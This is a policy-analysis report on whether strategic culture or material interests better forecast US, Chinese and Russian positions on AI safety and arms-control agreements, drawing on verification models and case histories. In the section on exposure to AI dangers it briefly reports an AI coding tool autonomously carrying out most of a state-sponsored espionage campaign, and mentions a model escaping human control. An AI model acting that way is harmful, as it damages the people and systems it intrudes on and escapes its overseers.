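# Can Strategic Culture Predict Great Power Positions on AI Safety Agreements?

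## The question and the terms it uses

An AI safety agreement is any commitment between states meant to reduce the dangers of advanced or military artificial intelligence, from a joint statement to a binding treaty. A negotiator who drafts one wants to know in advance what the United States, China and Russia will accept, such as whether China would let foreign inspectors into a data centre, or whether the United States would agree to a cap on a technology in which it leads. A negotiator who guesses wrong can spend years on a text that one of the three was never going to sign.

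Scholars of international relations disagree about what explains a state's position. Some look at the beliefs about force, secrecy and foreigners' intentions that its leaders have inherited. Others look at power, cost and vulnerability, and suspect that leaders mostly invoke national tradition to justify positions they already hold out of interest. The disagreement matters for drafting an agreement. If Chinese officials object to inspectors because foreigners once ran Chinese ports, an international inspectorate with Chinese staff might satisfy them. If they object because an inspection would show how few advanced chips China has, changing the inspectors' nationality won't help, and the drafter should focus on what the inspectors are allowed to see.

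### Culture, interest and position

Strategic culture means the beliefs and habits about force, threats and security that a state's decision-makers share and pass on. The political scientist Jack Snyder introduced the term in 1977, in a RAND Corporation report on Soviet nuclear doctrine. American planners assumed that Soviet generals thought about nuclear deterrence much as they did. Snyder argued that Soviet officers had learned other habits, from Russian history and from the interests of their own services, and might not follow American rules in a "limited" nuclear war. Researchers have argued ever since about how much the term covers.

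A historical narrative is a story about the national past that people use to interpret present choices. The best-known Chinese one is the "century of humiliation", which tells how foreign powers forced unequal treaties on a weak China between the start of the First Opium War in 1839 and the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. An official who hears a proposal for foreign inspectors and thinks of those treaties is using the narrative. A historical narrative differs from strategic culture, though the two are easy to confuse, because a government can teach a story in schools and repeat it in speeches without the officials who make decisions acting on it.

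A material-interest model explains what states do by power, cost, vulnerability and technical position, and leaves out national beliefs. Such a model can explain why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports an explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues that does not rely on Russian history: Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

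That refusal was a position, meaning anything a state proposes, accepts, signs or refuses in a negotiation. Whether the state later keeps its promises is a separate matter.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors do it when they walk through a missile factory, and analysts do it when they count silos on a satellite photograph. But as *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out, the openness that would calm a rival can also show the rival where one's own forces are weak. This problem, called the transparency–security trade-off, will come up repeatedly with AI.

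A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without either side giving up any missiles.

### Four kinds of agreement

"Will China sign an AI agreement?" has no useful answer, because the agreements on offer differ too much in what a state would have to give up. CNAS sorts arms control by the stage at which it applies: access to a technology, development and production, the number of weapons a state may hold, or their use in war. For AI, it makes sense to add arrangements that restrict nothing and to group the strictest ones together.

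| Kind of agreement | Example | What a signatory gives up | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, China and the United States among them, recognised risks from the most capable AI | Very little | There is hardly anything to check |
| Communication channel | A line for reporting AI incidents, one subject of the US–China talks of 2026 | Some information, at moments it chooses itself | By calling, and seeing whether anyone answers |
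| Limit on use | A pledge that human beings keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 | A military option | With difficulty, since software inside a command system does not show from outside |
| Limit on development, with inspection | A cap on the computing power that goes into training a model, with inspectors in data centres; no states have concluded one | Part of a technical lead, and some secrecy | Through the inspections |

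This report classifies agreements more by what they restrict than by their legal form. The Biden–Xi pledge, for example, is a limit on use, even though it was a statement by the two leaders and not a treaty. CNAS also counts non-binding instruments, and even tacit restraint, as arms control.

Suppose that over some years China receives ten proposals, eight for statements of principle and two for inspected limits, and accepts the eight but refuses the two. A forecaster who always answers "China will sign" is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about how China responds to inspections. Grouping the two kinds of proposal together inflates the apparent accuracy of every theory equally.

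There is also reason to expect the kinds of agreement to fare differently. CNAS argues that arms control works when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how useful a weapon is and how horrible or destabilising it seems, with usefulness mattering most. Feasibility depends on whether the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, whether states can comply, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them have to join. The ban on permanently blinding lasers did well partly because it was narrow and still let armies dazzle an enemy temporarily. A pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands has some of the same advantages, since the line is simple and few generals want to give that decision to a machine. A cap on training runs has almost none of these advantages, because the technology is valuable, nobody has agreed where the line should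 go, and checking compliance means giving a rival access.

### Explaining a choice, predicting a position, predicting compliance

People who say that a theory "accounts for" a state's behaviour may mean that it explains a choice the state has already made, that it predicts what position the state will take, or that it predicts whether the state will keep its word. A theory's success at one of these is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

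The failure of the Baruch Plan shows the gap between explaining and predicting. Self-interest explains it convincingly, because a state without the bomb had no reason to freeze the lead of the state that had it. But the same reasoning wrongly predicts who would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five nuclear-weapon states and barred all other members from getting the bomb. It implies that the five would sign and the rest would refuse. Most of the states without the bomb joined, while France and China, two of the five, stayed out until 1992.

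One can repair the rule by considering other interests. States without the bomb benefited when their neighbours also gave it up, and the treaty promised them civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues add that the two superpowers had by then become vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. These are good reasons, but a forecaster relying on the lesson of 1946 would have had to say beforehand which interests would outweigh which, and the explanation of 1946 does not help with that.

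Cultural explanations have the same problem. A long Russian habit of secrecy and suspicion explains the Soviet refusal at least as well as fear of American dominance does. Hatz also reviews other scholars who attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Because so many explanations fit this one refusal, we can't use it to decide which of them to trust next time.

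Compliance is a separate question from signing. In the 1930s the main naval powers, including Britain, the United States and Germany, agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before bringing its crew and passengers to safety. Correctly predicting that they would sign would have told an observer little about the war that followed, in which Germany and the United States both sank merchant ships without warning. A submarine has no room for another ship's crew and is easy to destroy on the surface. CNAS concludes that restraint did not last once these practical difficulties came to light. The governments' beliefs and interests when they signed were a poor guide to what their captains would be able to do.

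The negotiator's question is about positions, but compliance still matters indirectly because a government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason not to sign.

### What the United States, China and Russia bring to the table

An arms control agreement is easier to reach when few states have to join, but it achieves little if the states that make the weapon stay out. An AI agreement therefore needs the United States and China. Russia is included because, although it is a minor AI power, it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. It matters a great deal for some of the four kinds of agreement and very little for others.

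The United States leads China in AI models, but only by months. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Estimates from 2026 are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. The Chinese state press measures the gap in performance instead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. These figures are compatible because a small difference in performance can take months to close.

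China's own strength lies in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 at prices well below those of its American competitors. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a public leaderboard. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones. In an agreement, China can make a large concession by offering to restrain the release of models that the whole world uses, but its government would have to hold dozens of firms to the promise, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

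The gap in chips is far wider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, an American company, supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's main constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in usable form. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same two years. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will limit the company nearly as much as the memory shortage. Because American export controls keep the gap open,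 the US government can offer to loosen them in exchange for concessions. The US is also vulnerable, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power that has come into use since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts by ownership and leaves out smuggled chips, gives Chinese companies a share of just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China, though the true figure could be less than half that or more than double. Smuggling matters for any proposal to limit development through inspections, because an honest Chinese inventory would have to include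 hardware that came in against American law.

Russia has much less. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* recounts that the country's two processor designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, had their chips made in Taiwan until the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that Chinese factories have been unwilling to take over the work for fear of American sanctions. Russian firms can adapt existing models but lack the hardware to train large ones from scratch, and some of the best-known Russian products are reportedly built on Chinese open models. To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data in which China and Hong Kong supplied about 22% of Russia's imports of advanced processors and similar parts in 2021, a share that has since risen to 92%. Russian experts acknowledge the country's weakness. Jamestown Foundation's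 *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* quotes an assessment on a Moscow university's website that puts Russia three to five years behind in generative AI, and in the Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026), an economist ranks it only as a "secondary AI power".

Russia is, however, putting autonomy into the drones it uses in its current war. Even there it depends on foreign parts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that, of the AI-related components investigators identified in captured Russian systems, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9% from Chinese firms. This does not contradict the trade data, since an American part can reach Russia through Hong Kong. So a cap on training frontier models could work without Russia's signature for some years,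 but a rule about AI in nuclear command would need it. A rule about autonomous weapons would have little effect if the Russian army ignored it.

President Putin describes Russia's standing differently. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya report in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* that in the spring of 2026 he called Russia one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models for sensitive work such as government and defence. A Russian delegation that believed this might expect to be treated as the equal of the other two. It might then refuse a text that gave it a lesser place, which nobody would forecast from a count of chips.

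## The case that strategic culture shapes state positions

In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, Snyder (1977) asked whether Soviet commanders would recognise a small American nuclear strike as restraint and show restraint in return. American planners in the 1970s were working out how to fight a limited nuclear war, in which the United States would destroy a few military targets, hold back the rest of its arsenal and give Moscow time to reconsider. The plan could work only if Soviet commanders responded this way.

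Snyder concluded that nobody should count on mutual restraint in choosing targets and weapons, because this American idea went against deep-rooted Soviet beliefs. By strategic culture he meant the ideas, trained emotional reactions and habits that a country's strategic community shares about nuclear strategy. Its members acquire these through instruction or by imitating one another. An officer who has absorbed them over thirty years doesn't form a new view of nuclear war in each crisis, so an outsider might hope to predict his view.

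Snyder acknowledged that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even old beliefs could slowly change as technology changed, and that the temptations and constraints of the moment might also matter in a real crisis. No such war was fought, so we don't know whether he was right. A negotiator can still use the form of his argument, which is that a state may reject an arrangement that outsiders think would benefit it because its own officials understand the arrangement differently.

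The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) gives an example from exploratory talks in the mid-1950s. The Soviet side concentrated on the danger of another Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of 1941, this time with nuclear weapons on the battlefield. American planners thought more about threatening the enemy's homeland. The article also attributes the contrast to geography, since the United States was a sea power and the Soviet Union a land power. Geography is a material fact, though Colin Gray, the strategist who wrote of "national styles", counted it among the sources of culture.

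Officials tend to find this kind of reasoning persuasive. Reporting on a 2005 workshop held by a US defence agency, Stone, Twomey and Lavoy called strategic culture a "folk theorem" with enormous intuitive appeal, because it seems that if culture matters in general, it must matter to national security. People can hold such an intuition on very little evidence, so researchers' specific claims deserve a closer look.

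### Four generations of research

Scholars of strategic culture have made quite different claims. *Caveat Emptor* (2023), by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, divides the research into four generations, which share a scepticism towards theories that treat states as rational seekers of power.

Strategic culture researchers in the 1970s and 1980s looked for "dominant national beliefs" about force. Gray found technological optimism, impatience and a habit of moralising conflict in the American style of strategy. In a 1995 article, *Thinking about Strategic Culture*, Johnston recalled that people used such generalisations in the early 1980s to justify refining American strategies for fighting a nuclear war. Soviet commanders supposedly liked to strike first because of Russia's history of expansion abroad and autocracy at home. Americans supposedly fought rarely but as crusaders,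 because they had believed since the early republic that war was an aberration. Johnston objects that almost anything about a country could count as part of its strategic culture, so no behaviour could prove the account wrong.

Other, more cynical scholars of the 1980s thought that leaders draw on widely available ideas about violence to make using it against a chosen enemy look legitimate. If they are right, a forecaster can learn from a Chinese speech about the unequal treaties how Beijing would defend refusing an agreement, but very little about whether it will refuse.

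In the 1990s Johnston and others narrowed the term "strategic culture" to assumptions about the role and usefulness of military force that lead people to rank strategies in a certain order. The ranking "seems uniquely realistic and efficacious" to those who hold it. This definition let researchers test culture against other possible causes of a decision, although Gray objected that culture is the setting of a decision and cannot be isolated as a separate cause.

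Since about 2000, researchers have widened the term again to include beliefs about who "we" are, who threatens us and what the armed forces are for. They study small states and non-state groups as well as great powers, and they allow for cultural change. Johnston finds this work too eclectic and notes that it still mostly describes whole nations, even though the researchers acknowledge that nations contain rival subcultures. Most cultural writing on AI resembles this recent work because it starts from national identity or philosophy. The ranking from the 1990s is more useful for forecasting, though, because it identifies which of several options a government will prefer.

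### The central paradigm

Johnston derives the ranking from what he calls the central paradigm of a strategic culture, which consists of its answers to three questions: how frequent conflict is in human affairs, how far disputes are zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and how well violence works. Each answer can range from low to high.

An official who believes that war is inevitable, that a rival's gain is always their own state's loss, and that force settles disputes has reason to rank attack first, defence second and accommodation (diplomacy and concessions) last. Johnston calls this position hyper-militarist. An official who holds the opposite beliefs on all three is a hyper-pacifist and will reverse the order. Most people fall between the two. A general who expects constant conflict but doubts that force achieves much will probably put defence first, and one who thinks that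 rivals share some interests will bargain where those interests overlap.

One can derive a position on an agreement from these answers by treating signing as a form of accommodation. The hyper-militarist signs to gain time or constrain a rival, and expects everyone to cheat. An official with middling answers signs limits that both sides can verify. The hyper-pacifist signs gladly and may not care much about verification.

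The paradigm has two gaps for forecasting AI negotiations. First, it omits beliefs about secrecy, national status and foreign officials on home soil, which are the focus of the best-known accounts of China and Russia, so it cannot by itself predict a state's position on inspectors. Second, Johnston suggested in the 1995 article that many very different societies may share much the same hard-headed strategic culture. If officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all expect conflict and trust in force, culture could shape every position they take without helping anyone predict where they will differ.

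### From a belief to a forecast

To forecast a state's position from its culture, an analyst starts with what its officials say and write. Johnston recommends looking for metaphors, such as the "peace genes" that Chinese speakers attribute to their nation, and for analogies, such as Munich, Vietnam or the century of humiliation. He also recommends looking for maxims that people repeat without argument, such as that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. Missing arguments matter too. If nobody in a country ever argues that openness could make it safer, this may reflect a habit of mind that its officials no longer notice.

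The analyst then has to show that decision-makers share the belief and held it before the negotiation began. Public texts are risky evidence of this. *Cultural Realism*, Johnston's 1995 book on the Ming dynasty, describes rulers who professed Confucian ideals of peace and virtue but whose decisions followed a doctrine of preparing for war and taking the offensive. A scholar who had read only the official philosophy would have predicted their behaviour incorrectly.

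Deriving a preference from a historical analogy is difficult because the same analogy can support opposite conclusions. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in return for promises that he soon broke. An official guided by that experience may refuse to sign anything with a dictator, or may insist on a treaty with very strict inspections, so the analyst must explain which preference to expect and why.

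The remaining step is to predict a state's position before the state announces it, and precisely enough that the prediction could turn out wrong. For example, one could predict that China will refuse resident foreign inspectors even if Chinese inspectors get the same rights in America. Predicting only that China will protect its sovereignty is too vague, because that fits nearly anything China might do.

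A forecast may also fail even when the state really holds the belief behind it. Johnston mentions organisations' standing procedures, domestic opposition, a leader's personality and the adversary's actions, any of which can keep the belief from determining the decision. He calls it bad analysis to assume that a factor explains an outcome without testing it against other factors.

### China, the United States and Russia

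The account of China begins with the century of humiliation, when the unequal treaties gave foreign powers control over Chinese tariffs and let them run their own courts in China. An official brought up on this story may see an international agreement as a way for strong states to hold down a weaker one, and a foreigner with a legal right of entry as an agent of those states. Such an official will want China to sign only as an equal and to let no foreigner exercise authority on its territory.

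Western arms control specialists also speak of a Chinese culture of opacity, based on the belief that a weaker power is safer when a stronger one doesn't know exactly what it has. This belief and the memory of the treaties both lead China to refuse inspectors in its data centres, so people often treat them as the same thing. But they would have different effects if the proposal were instead for a sealed meter that reported a data centre's chip use to Washington without anyone entering the building, with an identical meter in Virginia reporting to Beijing. The memory of the treaties would give China no strong reason to refuse the meter, but the belief in opacity would.

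It is uncertain whether the relevant officials hold either belief. Johnston finds elements of several strategic cultures in China. One is militaristic and draws on Maoist ideas of struggle and a Leninist fear of ideological contamination. Another is ordinary realpolitik, in which the state defends its sovereignty with force and institutions but recognises some shared interests. A third is the liberal view that economic interdependence and multilateral bodies can keep conflict in check. Officials with the militaristic outlook would regard most AI agreements as traps, while those with the liberal outlook would sign many of them. Predicting China's position from its strategic culture therefore requires knowing whose views prevail.

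American exceptionalism is the belief that the United States differs in kind from other nations and has a right, or a duty, to lead them. In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) trace its technological form to Max Weber's Protestant ethic, in which hard work and worldly success were signs of salvation, and to the "technological sublime", which in American history has meant taking pride in the nation's inventions as proof of its superiority. They argue that the two together encourage faith in the market, light regulation and the conviction that America should be first.

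If inventors do best when their own government leaves them alone, a treaty looks like regulation by foreigners, so American officials would distrust binding international limits and prefer voluntary principles and standards that they write themselves. Hine and Floridi don't draw this conclusion, since their subject is domestic policy. The Senate's refusal to let the country join the League of Nations after the First World War fits the account, but it may also reflect the Constitution's requirement that two thirds of the senators present approve a treaty, which lets a minority block one even if most Americans would accept it. The country's lead in AI also gives it a reason to refuse a cap, whatever its culture. The cultural account would differ from that explanation if it implied that the United States would keep refusing after losing its lead.

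The strategic culture account of Russia combines a desire for status with a fear of encirclement. Bendett (2021), in *Advanced military technology in Russia*, writes that Moscow sees itself as a great power in conflict with more powerful competitors. Memories of invasion, especially in 1941, feed the fear of encirclement. In 2020 the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that President Putin's course had restored Russia's standing as a country without which the world's problems are hard to solve.

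A state that fears stronger neighbours has reason to want legal limits on their weapons, even limits that other countries drafted. But if it also cares about its rank, it will object to a text that others wrote and expect it to sign. An account that includes both beliefs can explain acceptance by fear and refusal by pride, so it predicts neither unless the analyst says in advance which belief will prevail.

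Applied to the four kinds of agreement, the three accounts lead to roughly these forecasts:

| Kind of agreement | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Accepts, if it is voluntary | Accepts, if it affirms the equality of states | Accepts, if Russia helped to write it |
| Communication channel | Accepts | Accepts, but decides for itself what to report | Accepts, above all with Washington |
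| Limit on use | Accepts a political pledge, resists a treaty | Accepts a pledge without inspection | Accepts, if each state judges its own compliance |
| Limit on development, with inspection | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, unless it has the same rights as the United States |

The cultural accounts agree at the top of the table and almost agree at the bottom. Someone who knew nothing about the three countries' histories would get most of the table right just by assuming that states prefer less burdensome promises. The cultural accounts add predictions about the conditions of an agreement: who drafts the text, whether it is binding, and who judges compliance. These conditions matter a great deal to negotiators, but the accounts are also most at risk of being wrong about them.

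Snyder warned Americans not to assume that Soviet officers thought like them. Johnston warns against the opposite mistake, which he calls "maximum difference imaging". Americans like to think that the Chinese excel at long-term planning and deception, as in Henry Kissinger's well-known comparison of Chinese strategy to the board game Go. Chinese writers describe Americans as bent on hegemony and their own people as peaceful by nature. Johnston proposes dropping the national labels and saying only that a country's current decision-makers hold a certain type of strategic culture. An analyst who follows this advice has to make a new forecast whenever the decision-makers or their outlook change.

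### Cultural readings of AI policy

Hine and Floridi compared 16 American policy documents on AI with four national and 28 local Chinese ones. To identify each document's distinctive topics, they gave high scores to words that were common in it but rare in the others. The Chinese documents were more consistent in focus, with seven words ranking highly in at least three quarters of them, while no word did so in the American set. The American documents also focused more on China than the Chinese ones did on America. The full 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 205 times, while only one of the four Chinese national documents mentions America, mostly in passing.

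Hine and Floridi explain Chinese policy through Confucianism, in which a ruler guides society towards harmony much as a father guides a family. "Harmony" appears in two Chinese sets of principles for AI ethics, and draft rules from 2021 prohibited recommendation algorithms from upsetting the social order. Hine and Floridi concede that the Communist Party, with its ambition to lead the world in AI, does not purely embody Confucian thought. They also found more than 400 close similarities in wording between local plans and a national one, and wonder whether some local officials were displaying loyalty, which would make the documents poor evidence of what officials believed.

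American policy presents a different difficulty because it changed with each administration. The documents stressed diversity under President Obama, "American values" and competition in the first Trump administration, and a contest of values with China under President Biden. The Protestant ethic can't have changed that much in five years, so it does not explain these shifts, which are the kind a negotiator needs to foresee. Hine and Floridi conclude that the two countries' visions "need not be fundamentally incompatible" and that there is room for dialogue, but they do not forecast which agreements either government would sign.

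*Orchestrating Power* (2025), a comparison of the same three powers, uses strategic culture to explain America's lead in digital technology, China's rise and Russia's lag. It argues that states do well when their culture and institutions help private firms innovate and when officials guide those firms without commanding them. The argument is about technological strength rather than negotiating positions, but it makes culture and interest harder to separate as explanations of those positions. If culture helped determine how many chips and AI companies a country has, then a forecaster who counts chips is already measuring some of culture's effects.

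The article's German example is less convincing. Eastern Germany still lags behind the west despite sharing its institutions since 1990, which the article takes as a sign of lasting cultural differences. But East and West Germans lived in one country until 1945. If their cultures now differ, the most likely cause is forty years under different institutions, which is a short time for supposedly deep beliefs to change.

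Russia's conduct in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, is better suited to a cultural forecast. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single objection can stop a proposal. Up to 2022, Russia opposed a treaty, a new protocol, a political declaration and even a code of conduct. Its delegates argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

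Much of what Russian delegates said fits the idea of a great power that fears others will write the rules. In a 2018 working paper, Russia objected to dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" according to "the political preferences of a particular group of States". It agreed that humans must keep control of weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and its delegates dismissed shared standards of "meaningful" control as subjective. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, the delegation complained that European Union restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position", and it held up the meeting over procedure.

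Russia's opposition to limits on military AI gives the identity reading some further support, because a country that is behind in the field might be expected to welcome limits on the leaders. But a country that hopes to catch up may not want limits either, and Russian arms manufacturers have their own reasons to oppose them. The United States, India and Israel also thought it too early for new rules, so that view does not depend on a Russian identity. By 2021, however, the United States and several allies were proposing voluntary measures, such as a guide to good practice, while Russia still saw no need for any new framework, and the identity reading would have to explain that remaining difference.

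The identity reading predicts that Russia will keep resisting new rules, though anyone who expected it to repeat its last position would predict the same. It also predicts that Russia will stay out of any treaty that other states negotiate in a forum where it has no veto. Finally, it predicts that Russia will be more open to arguments about accidental escalation and nuclear stability than to arguments about human dignity, because diplomats who raise escalation and stability are treating it as one of the powers responsible for world order. Diplomats could test this last prediction by proposing the same restriction to Moscow twice, once on each ground. If Russia refused both times, the restriction would seem to matter more to Moscow than being recognized as such a power.

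## The case that material interests decide

A simpler explanation of Russia's resistance to rules on autonomous weapons is that its generals want the weapons. It requires no appeal to Operation Barbarossa or national pride, and it explains equally well why the other states thought new rules premature.

The history of weapons bans gives some support to explanations based on material interests. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. States with very different histories have made this distinction, and CNAS attributes it largely to military value. A nuclear weapon can decide a war, whereas gas mainly slows an army down by making its soldiers fight in masks.

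The claim that states follow their interests can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies which interests count and how to measure them. Four models do this in different ways, and their predictions about AI don't all agree.

### The leader and the laggard

Structural realism starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states. Nobody has to rescue a state that falls behind, so each government watches its power relative to its rivals'. It may turn down a deal that would benefit everyone if a rival would gain more. To forecast positions, structural realists need to know who leads in a technology, by how much, and whether the gap is growing. They expect the leading state to resist limits on its lead and those behind it to favour limits on others.

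Arms control then becomes another way to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that states pursue it for disarmament, stability or advantage, and that successful agreements, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, have served several of these purposes at once. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) likewise observes that great powers have often used arms control to codify their advantages. The dispute over missile defence fits this pattern well. President Putin has repeatedly demanded legally binding limits on missile defence before any further nuclear reductions, and Péczeli thinks the United States is unlikely to accept a cap on its interceptors.

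Whether a limit serves a state's material interests depends on the limit's form. Suppose American companies train their largest models with 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies with 15. A common cap of 100 would hold American companies at their current level and let Chinese companies catch up, so China should favor it and the United States should not. A freeze at 100 and 15 would preserve the gap, so their preferences should reverse. The rule that leaders resist limits therefore holds only for the common cap, and a forecaster has to ask how the states would rank under the proposed limit some years after signing.

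In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that China wants international rules because it is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which companies build products) and in the hardware to run them. In their view, rules would slow everyone else while China sped up. They want the United States to refuse such rules and to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent. Their argument predicts China's position but only recommends one for the United States, and governments don't always follow good advice about their own power.

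Structural realism thus predicts that the United States will refuse a common cap on training and that China will welcome one if it binds the Americans in practice. Russia, which is furthest behind, should be the most eager to restrain the other two. That prediction is hard to reconcile with Russia's record on autonomous weapons. A realist can reply that Russia hoped to catch up, but would have to include that hope in the model before making the prediction.

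### What a limit costs and what it prevents

In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a model that leaves relative power out. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) deals with pollution and has two inputs. One is a country's ecological vulnerability, meaning how much damage the pollution does to it. The other is its abatement cost, meaning what it would have to spend to carry out its position, as a share of national income. Each can be high or low, which gives four roles:

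| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of action | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of action | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules because the problem hurts them and they can fix it cheaply. Draggers resist because they would pay a lot to solve a problem that mostly hurts others. Bystanders could act cheaply but have little reason to. Intermediates have good reason to act, but acting would be expensive.

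The model's record is mixed. In *National Self-interest* (2002), Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that it mostly predicted countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer. On acid rain, it explained the pushers well, but countries in the other three groups mostly stayed passive. Ian Rowlands sorted 24 countries into three expected responses to climate change, and 11 behaved as predicted. Assigning the responses at random would get eight right on average, and at least 11 right about one time in seven. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer the model only as a first estimate.

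Applying Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's classification to AI means replacing ecological vulnerability with exposure to AI's dangers. There is evidence that all three great powers are exposed. Dodge and Hochberg cite an April 2026 announcement by the American company Anthropic that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign against about thirty targets, in which Anthropic's coding tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work autonomously. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. American, Chinese and Russian offices all run software that such models can break into, and a model that escaped human control would endanger everyone. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their classification becomes less reliable when countries differ little on an input, so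 for AI it has to distinguish the three powers mainly by cost.

A cap on training would burden the United States most, because it has most of the world's AI computing power. It would burden China less, but still heavily. Russia would give up almost nothing, because its companies lack the computing power to train frontier models. In the model, Russia is therefore a pusher for such a cap, or a bystander if its leaders feel safe. The United States and China are intermediates if they feel exposed and draggers if they don't.

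A Russian army that relies on drones would lose a lot from a ban on autonomous weapons, so here the model classifies Russia as an intermediate or a dragger. That fits Russia's conduct better than the realist prediction does. Because a state's potential losses differ between agreements, a forecaster should apply the model to one agreement at a time.

Positions can also change as costs fall. In the ozone case, countries agreed to stricter rules as abatement became cheaper. Countries with abatement technology to sell favoured strict rules partly for that reason. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta add that side payments can persuade a reluctant state to agree. For China, the obvious one would be access to American chips. A structural realist would expect Washington to refuse, since the chips would help China catch up.

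### What inspectors would see

States rarely limit their arms, and neither a lead over rivals nor high costs fully explain why. Military spending was about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016. Two rivals could in principle sign a treaty fixing whatever balance of power their arms race would produce, and save the money. Even a government that insists on superiority should prefer to get it for less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore look for something that blocks deals both sides would like.

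Arms control agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is that states fear cheating. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in, and good enough inspections would make trust unnecessary. But inspections create a transparency–security trade-off, since inspectors looking for one weapon may also learn how to get past a site's guards.

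Coe and Vaynman turn this into a condition. In their model one state monitors another, which can secretly try to build a forbidden weapon. The attempt costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. Success would bring a gain of G. The most that the agreement can offer the state for complying is S, which it loses if it builds the weapon or if the other side catches it trying. Let t be the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If one leaves out the discounting of future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay as long as

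[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from trying to cheat, and the right side is the expected gain. If the weapon is worth 60, the cost is 1, the agreement is worth 10, and the chance of success is 10 percent per period, the right side is 5 and t must be at least 44 percent. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, t must be at least 76 percent, so a weapon that a state can build quickly needs much closer monitoring.

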